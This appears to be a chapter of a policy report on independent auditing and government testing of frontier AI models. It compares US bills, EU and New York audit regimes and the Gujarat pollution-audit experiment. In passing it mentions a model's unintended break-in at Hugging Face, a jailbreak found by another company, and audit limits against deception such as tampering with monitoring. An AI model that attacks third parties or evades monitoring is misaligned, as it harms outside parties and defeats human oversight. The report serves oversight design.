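### Evaluators inside companies under the SAFE AI Act

By September 2026, Senate leaders were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, though its decision could be challenged in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

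The SAFE AI Act, a House draft from early December, matches Klobuchar's position in that argument. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current federal proposals.

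The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company improves its models, or how much computing power and other resources it uses to develop them, and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to check compliance with such a limit, because the relevant evidence is in the company's internal records. Another part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, presumably including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

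Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, the main testing duties would begin on 1 September 2028. At the current pace, METR's time horizons would double five times over that period, a 32-fold increase. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. Even so, private verification under the July FRONTIER bill would begin three months later than these duties if the bill's first licence came nine months after enactment. The government would need time to recruit and clear evaluators for several companies, but Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the companies that already have agreements with CAISI.

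### Public and private testers compared

A government tester has an obvious advantage in legal power, but only if legislators have provided it.

| Tester | Access to models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| UK AISI | By agreement | None |
| CAISI at present | By agreement | None of its own |
| Energy Department, Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Compulsory, including weights | Only developers that take part may release |
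| Government evaluators, SAFE AI Act draft | From inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce can block release |
| Licensed verifier, July FRONTIER bill | Compulsory once hired | Refers imminent dangers to the Secretary |

The last line shows that Congress can also give private testers a right of access. But a public official keeps the power to stop a model in all of these designs, so the choice is mostly about who gathers and judges the evidence.

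Government testers have a clear advantage on questions that involve secrets. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) expects CAISI to obtain classified information more easily than a private verifier could. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which details are both secret and important. Private testers could obtain security clearances, but this is slow, and the government would still decide what to show them. When testing is classified, however, the public has to trust the result without being able to check it.

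Private organisations can pay staff more than government bodies can. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000, about two-fifths of METR's top advertised salary. CAISI's $15 million budget, which Sexton considers far too small for systematic testing, makes it even harder to compete for staff. But the pay gap may matter less than it appears to. By May 2024, within about a year of its creation, UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, more than METR lists today. People evidently join public testers for other reasons, such as early access to models and influence on policy.

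The complaint that government is slow applies more to rulemaking than to testing. Sexton notes that frontier models come out every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. Yet UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and published its report within three weeks, and few private testers could be faster. Legislation and rulemaking take much longer, and licensed private verifiers would have to wait for them too.

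The strongest argument against giving a government body sole control of testing is that politics may influence its decisions. On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, his administration used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had found the model unusually dangerous. Another company had discovered a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier tests. The government did not suspend access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton says had similar capabilities. It later lifted the Fable 5 suspension without explaining why. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so observers could easily suspect a political motive whether or not there was one.

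Private verifiers would not have prevented this, because the government acted without waiting for any tester's findings. A law could do more by requiring published reasons and allowing appeals in court, whoever runs the tests. Private verifiers might still make political interference easier to notice, since an official who overruled an independent report would have to explain why. But they have their own conflict of interest if the developer pays them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps.

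Article 92 of the EU's AI Act combines some of the advantages of government testing and testing by independent experts. The Commission decides when a model needs examining and can compel the developer to cooperate, but it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Those experts answer to the Commission and do not depend on the developer for their next contract. The main obstacle is again the shortage of qualified people.

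## What an auditor certifies, and what earlier audit laws produced

An expert appointed by the European Commission and an accountant hired under the Illinois law could examine the same model and answer different questions. An auditor may check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether that framework meets a standard set by someone else, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can fully follow its own framework and still release a model that is too dangerous.

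Suppose Lakeshore, the imaginary Chicago developer, promises to add safeguards against biological misuse once a model scores 60 per cent on the virology test that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Its new model scores 55 per cent, so Lakeshore releases it without the safeguards. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and applied the rule, and signs a clean report. But expert virologists average only 22 per cent on these questions, so an outside standard that required safeguards at expert level would have required them for this model.

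Someone judging whether the risk was acceptable would also have to ask how much a model that scores well would help a person in a real laboratory, how many people might try to misuse it, and what else would stop them. If the model gave novices substantial help and Lakeshore had no other protection, the risk would be unacceptable, whatever the compliance auditor had concluded.

A developer may also get its facts wrong. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that assessors should repeat a developer's capability tests and attack its safeguards, as well as check compliance and judge the framework. A tester with better prompts might get Lakeshore's model to score 65 per cent. The model would then have crossed Lakeshore's own threshold without the company knowing, and an auditor who only read the records would not know either.

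### How sure the auditor is

Two auditors may answer the same question with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure the auditor's certainty, not the developer's safety, so an auditor could be highly certain that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
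|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts, written reasoning and some company documents for one system | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
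| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it had tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

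The higher levels are meant to prevent audits whose findings are accurate for the part examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor might approve a well-controlled public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might change a filter after the test. Strong security around a public product also achieves little if thieves can copy the weights from a badly protected server.

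Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol closely fits the description of AAL-1, while its team inside Anthropic seems nearer to AAL-2. The Illinois audit is harder to place because it gives auditors AAL-2's access to company documents but no explicit right even to send the model a prompt.

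The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. It describes these estimates as very uncertain. At the minimum price, one AAL-2 audit a year for each of five developers would cost $5 million, less than METR's estimated technical payroll. Cost is therefore unlikely to keep the leading developers from AAL-2, but they would have to open their records, and someone would have to find the auditors.

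A higher assurance level does not make up for a weak audit question. An AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that Lakeshore follows its framework, including the 60 per cent threshold, even if that threshold is poorly chosen.

### The missing standards

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules that the company did not write, but no comparable rules exist for frontier AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that proposals for compulsory audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. Khan was examining OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

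Khan argues that the duties in the blueprint have to be carried out in sequence. Before audits can begin, people have to agree on how to measure the dangers, define terms such as "severe risk", and certify auditors. No accepted measure exists for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, although both are central to the blueprint. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

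Congress can displace state laws with a single sentence, but measurement methods take longer to develop. Khan warns that if Congress displaces the state laws first, they will be gone before the federal system works. Khan also points out that an audit of a developer's own framework does not test whether the developer's public report is complete or its redactions are justified.

The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because UK AISI's Zero Energy test gave a clear result and other testers could build something similar without an official standard. The argument is much stronger for the question of whether a model would try to undermine human control.

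CDT is more concerned that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, or the harms that affect people most. For example, audits limited to catastrophic risk will not reveal discrimination or fraud. CDT's Miranda Bogen and her team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by their breadth and the assessor's independence. In her talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen argued that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. She wants policymakers to define the goal, choose a suitable mix of methods, set specific metrics and fund independent oversight. By these criteria, a law that only requires an "independent audit" leaves out most of the important decisions.

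Supporters of early audits reply that standards develop through practice, because auditors must make judgements before others can criticise them, and a profession with no clients has little reason to write rules. Brundage and colleagues want to start with the audits that are possible now, pilot the harder ones, and borrow methods from older industries.

Developers described their own practices in a Frontier Model Forum technical report on third-party assessments (2025). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise.

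These documents mainly cover how testers should work and do not settle how dangerous a model may be. Even their rules on independence are disputed. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers.

New York City and the European Union both required audits of algorithms before there was an agreed way to do them. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether doing audits leads to good standards.

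### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for bias by sex and race, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer complies by publishing the ratio, even if the ratio is low.

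In late 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, with only 11 employers posting both.

These numbers are probably low mainly because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't see which duties apply to either. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

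The study calls this "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit might be breaking the law, but it might also have no such software or use it in a way the law does not cover. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. A published audit might supply the evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Some auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The public was probably seeing mainly the good results, since only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, while auditors believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it.

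The Cornell sample leaned towards employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and it was taken when the law was only a few months old. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits by November 2024. But enforcement remained weak, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in 32 companies' posted audits, where the city's consumer protection department had found one problem.

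The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Its reviewers also did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The city also left much of the method to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules specify what to report but not how to get access to the software, what other evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent the software, so they and their auditors often cannot examine the vendor's system or training data.

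### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a much bigger task. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with dozens of obligations. Some are concrete, such as telling users promptly when the platform removes a post. Others are open-ended, such as the duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public debate. This duty resembles those in AI safety laws more than anything in New York does.

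The auditors have published plenty of criticism. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| Result | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
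| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% (19 of 23) |

A service can pass nearly every obligation and still get a negative overall opinion, so neither figure means much alone. KPMG's pass rate also seems to leave out the cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, since the shares for obligations add up to 100 per cent without them. Those cases include some of the most important obligations.

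Auditors found fault most readily when a duty was specific. In the second round, 43 per cent of the reports had a negative opinion on whether the platform notified people of its decisions in time and explained how to challenge them. Auditors were far more cautious about systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, and seldom judged whether it had assessed them correctly.

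The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on these articles because the European Commission was already investigating. They argued that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. An industry group of large audit firms had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

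Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) finds no legal basis for auditors to skip an obligation that is under investigation. The auditors also could not cite a lack of cooperation, since EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

Only one auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the systemic-risk articles and hired BDO for the next round. BDO followed the industry group's advice to give no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG's comparison then lists no negative opinions for X on individual obligations, so part of the improvement between the two rounds came from BDO not giving conclusions.

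Holznagel also criticises the auditors' standards. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and, where possible, added Meta's own definitions of words such as "promptly". Its contract said that it would not interpret the law. EY could therefore confirm that Facebook met Facebook's own understanding of the law. An auditor who checks a frontier developer against the developer's own framework is in a similar position. Different auditors also interpreted the same rule differently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms make influencers label advertisements, and all eight passed despite these inconsistencies.

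The auditors were weakest on the technology. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's recommendation system but gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. In the second round, no platform received a negative opinion on the articles about recommendation systems, but this is not very reassuring if auditors still exclude the algorithms from their opinions.

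The audits did have some value. They revealed, for instance, that Facebook allows itself 72 hours to deal with a complaint that the law requires it to handle in a timely way, so critics can now argue about whether that is fast enough. Holznagel thinks the DSA is meant to work like this, with platforms, auditors, regulators and others each interpreting a vague duty until they reach some agreement.

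But the audit firms largely set the first standards themselves through their practice, and they tended to check paperwork and avoid difficult judgements. The Commission had not corrected them by the end of 2025, when the second round of audits came out. Practice does produce standards, as supporters of early audits say, but those standards may be low unless a regulator objects early.

### Lessons for a handful of frontier developers

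New York's biggest problem should not recur, because a state can list the few companies above its thresholds and will notice if one of them has no auditor. Frontier developers also own the models being audited, so an auditor does not need a software vendor's cooperation. An Illinois developer would find it harder than a New York employer to hide an unwelcome report, because it must send the state a copy, though it may redact the copy first.

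The Comptroller's findings are more relevant. The city's reviewers missed at least 16 possible violations in audits that consisted mostly of simple ratios. An official reading a long report on a frontier model's safeguards would need much more expertise, and would see less of the evidence if the developer had redacted the report. With only about five developers, a state could at least examine every report closely. Khan suggests that with so few companies, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to create a private auditing profession.

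The DSA auditors' reluctance to judge open-ended risks would probably carry over to AI audits too. The July FRONTIER bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk is at least as vague as anything in Articles 34 and 35. Accounting firms would have every reason to check only the developer's procedures. Regulators could make that harder by setting definite tests and thresholds, since the DSA auditors found failures when they had something specific to measure.

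Lawmakers should also decide in advance what an auditor must do when a developer already faces legal action. California's Attorney General is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could cite such a case as a reason to give no opinion on the company's handling of incidents, at the time the public most wants one. A law could require the auditor to reach a conclusion on the available evidence and to state what evidence was missing.

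Neither law has produced much evidence on whether audits reduce harm. *Null Compliance* could not determine whether discrimination in hiring had gone up or down. The effect of audits on catastrophic risk would be even harder to measure, because hiring software makes many decisions that researchers could in principle count, while a catastrophe might never happen even if the safeguards were bad.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under the DSA's strictest rules (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which include independent audits (Rijo 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). OpenAI will therefore need an auditor for ChatGPT in Europe before the Illinois duty begins in 2028, and that audit will offer a more direct comparison. It will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, not biological weapons. But the auditor will have to decide whether to give an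 opinion on how a frontier model behaves or to decline, as EY did with YouTube's algorithms.

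## Who chooses the auditor, who pays and who controls publication

OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor that examines ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. X did the same when it hired BDO to replace FTI Consulting, which had given it negative opinions on systemic risk. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other audit firms could see that FTI had lost a client after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues point out that banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not solve this problem, because the auditor may still expect the result to affect its future work or access.

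This can matter even when the auditor is honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

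Auditors with a formal duty to the government can still face pressure from the company that employs them. American aviation officials let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, 39 per cent of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management in internal surveys, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

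### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change an auditor's incentives comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to hold specified qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any auditor who filed a false report.

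The regulator, the auditors and the plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

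- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

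Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, repeat readings | New system, auditors | New system, repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
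| Dust at 75 to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. As the second row shows, auditors had tended to report figures just under the limit, which let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. This continued to some extent under the new system.

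In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small reduction in air pollution could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, though they give good reasons to think that the extreme readings were genuine.

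Truthful reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably not work alone. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if plants could choose their auditors. Two of the changes have some separate evidence behind them. Reported pollution in the new system rose sharply when accuracy-based pay began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate even at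 plants in the old system. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison. A legislature that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80 per cent reduction in false reports.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and the auditors in Gujarat made up numbers. An AI auditor under pressure seems more likely to ask a narrow question or choose mild wording, and repeating the test would not reveal either. METR has also published criticism of companies whose cooperation it needs. Still, the Gujarat study is strong evidence that certificates, qualifications and the threat of being struck off can fail when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

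### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had to judge work it had helped to design, and it risked losing $52 million in fees if it disputed the accounts.

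Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. The Act also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. A committee of the client's board, rather than the client's managers, now hires the auditor.

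But the company being audited still pays the auditor, and it can keep the same audit firm indefinitely as long as the firm changes the partner who leads the audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change firms as well, but Congress did not require it.

The later evidence on audit quality is mixed. Brundage and colleagues report that the oversight board's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking, that auditors still depend on their clients, and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. But they also cite research finding that audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Sarbanes-Oxley is harder to evaluate than the Gujarat reforms because it applied to all American public companies, leaving no similar group under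 the old rules for comparison.

### Safeguards in AI laws and bills

| Safeguard | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No | No | California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators |
| Pooled fees | No | Not for compliance audits | – |
| Limit on years with one client | No | Not for compliance audits | EU Digital Services Act: ten years |
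| Cooling-off period for staff | No, but the report must list conflicts | Left to federal rules for licensed verifiers | – |
| Ban on other business with the client | Bans a "financial interest" but does not mention consulting | The same for compliance auditors | EU Digital Services Act: no related services for a year before or after the audit |
| Inspection of auditors | Not in the audit clause | Government can repeat a verifier's work and revoke its licence | – |
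| Penalty for a false report | None for the auditor in the audit clause | Loss of licence for verifiers | – |

The Illinois rules on conflicts of interest, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as detailed, mostly require disclosure. They let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The July FRONTIER bill adds licensing, which Gujarat also had. The bill's stronger protections are that the verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, and that the government can repeat an assessment.

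**Assignment.** AB 1 comes closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to examine a model. But an official who chooses the evaluator could pick a friendly one for a favoured company or a hostile one for a company in political trouble. A random draw among qualified candidates would make this harder. The developer could object to a candidate, for instance one who had worked for a rival, but would have to give a reason. A fixed, non-renewable term would also give the evaluator less reason to please the company.

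Brundage and colleagues suggested several alternatives to developers paying their auditors directly, including payment by insurers and an industry levy, and wanted progress by the end of 2026. Illinois has since passed a law under which developers pay directly. Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a common fund, but none of the laws and bills in the table creates one for compliance audits.

The size of the fee matters as well as who pays it. In Gujarat, low fees were a sign that auditors were skipping the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic frontier AI audit would cost at least $300,000, so a fee of $50,000 should worry a regulator. The Illinois General Assembly did not require audit reports to disclose the fee.

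**Former employees and other business.** Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be as reluctant to offend it as one who used to work there. They also want auditors to keep auditing separate from consulting. Otherwise, an accounting firm could help a developer write its safety framework and then certify that the developer follows it. A firm that resells a developer's models would have a similar conflict.

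Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one for financial auditors, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The board could have a second auditor repeat some of the work with the same access. If an audit contains ten tests and the second auditor repeats two at random, there is a 20 per cent chance of picking a single falsified test and a 78 per cent chance of picking at least one of five. Random checks are therefore better at deterring routine cheating than at catching a single false result. They would work best for capability tests, which produce a number that someone else can try to reproduce.

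**Liability.** In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report. But the Act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to developers, so any penalty for a dishonest auditor would have to come from other laws, such as those on fraud. The July FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the verifier's lead official to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, but it would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

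Heavy liability might lead small testers to refuse to examine the most dangerous models. They also need protection from developers that sue over honest but damaging reports. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow good practice, and want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Any cap on damages should not cover reports the auditor knew were false.

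### Who decides what the public can read

A developer has good reasons to see a report before publication, since it might contain trade secrets, dangerous details or mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible if the developer wants to learn from the test, but the same discretion allows a developer to schedule a test too late for the findings to affect a release.

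Problems arise when the developer alone decides which reasons justify secrecy. The Illinois Act does not require anyone independent to check the developer's redactions, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. An auditor who thought the developer's public summary was misleading might therefore not be free to say so.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm that any summary is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. They would give the company set opportunities to correct factual errors and respond to findings, and keep a record of its objections. They also suggest that auditors register their questions and criteria before seeing the results. This would leave a record if a company later got an awkward question dropped, and would prevent the auditor from changing the criteria to suit the findings.

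At a minimum, auditors should be free to publish their conclusion, how confident they are in it, and whether the redactions hide evidence it depends on, as METR could after its study of Anthropic's research. Delays should also be limited, for example to the 30 business days the EU's code of practice normally allows. A deadline works best if publication follows automatically unless the developer persuades an arbitrator that more time is necessary. Otherwise, the developer can keep asking for extensions.

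Developers can also influence a report without editing it. Brundage and colleagues note that testers may soften their conclusions because they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. This is hard to detect, since readers cannot see what the testers chose to leave out. Some developers do not name their testers, so readers cannot check for conflicts of interest. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without saying who had done them.

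Some organisations have less to lose if their relationships with developers end. A member of the research group Redwood wrote, in a discussion of the LessWrong essay *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models has more to lose. A legal right of access would only partly protect it if the developer could still replace the auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can, so that the company would gain less by hiding bad evidence.

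### Few auditors and few clients

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Between them they had several hundred plants as clients, so most could afford to lose one. Frontier AI has only about five leading developers and a few specialist testers.

Rules from financial auditing are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same fees, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. A specialist in frontier AI could not meet either limit even if it audited all five leading developers. A large accounting firm could easily meet both, but would have to bring in technical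 experts from outside.

Each further rule removes more candidates. Suppose six teams are competent to audit a developer. Two sell it other services, one has a leader who recently worked there, and another has reached the limit on consecutive years. That leaves two, and one of them may be busy. Developers may also object to an auditor who has just seen a rival's secrets, which is hard to avoid when the same few teams audit every developer.

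Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the developer, but would let other members of the team own shares if they disclosed them. They would let someone who had recently left the developer do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. They also recommend training graduate students and other academic researchers as auditors, because many have the necessary technical skills and no stake in a developer.

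Cooling-off periods and bans on other business shrink the pool of auditors, but assignment, pooled fees and random checks do not. The experiment in Gujarat improved the reports of firms that were already in the market. If auditors are scarce, lawmakers should therefore start by changing who chooses and pays them, and can be more flexible about past jobs as long as the auditors disclose them.

Random checks require a second group of competent testers, preferably one that does not compete for the same audits. Gujarat used engineering colleges, which did not work as auditors for the plants in the experiment. University laboratories could do the same for AI, but they would need access to the models and enough computing power to repeat the tests.

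## Computing power and model access for academic labs

A university lab that wants to repeat a test of an AI model needs several things that a normal department budget doesn't cover. It needs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run models, and engineers to keep them working. To study a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, the lab needs credits to pay for queries, and the model has to stay the same until the study ends. Many questions also require access to a model's internals.

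Universities tend to plan for computing hardware but not for the engineers needed to run it. An expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that GPU clusters are not enough "unless there is somebody that knows how to use them properly". *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) reports that academic software often stops working when the people who wrote it move on, and suggests that universities hire research software engineers. Universities would be competing with METR and the AI developers for some of the same people.

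Companies can change closed models while researchers are studying them. Anthropic has updated the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to block fewer harmless questions, so a study of refusals would have got different results before and after the update, though the model's name stayed the same. With the successor model, Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send flagged biology queries to the older Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A researcher who overlooked this could publish Opus 5's answers as Fable 5.2's. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

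### The price of one study

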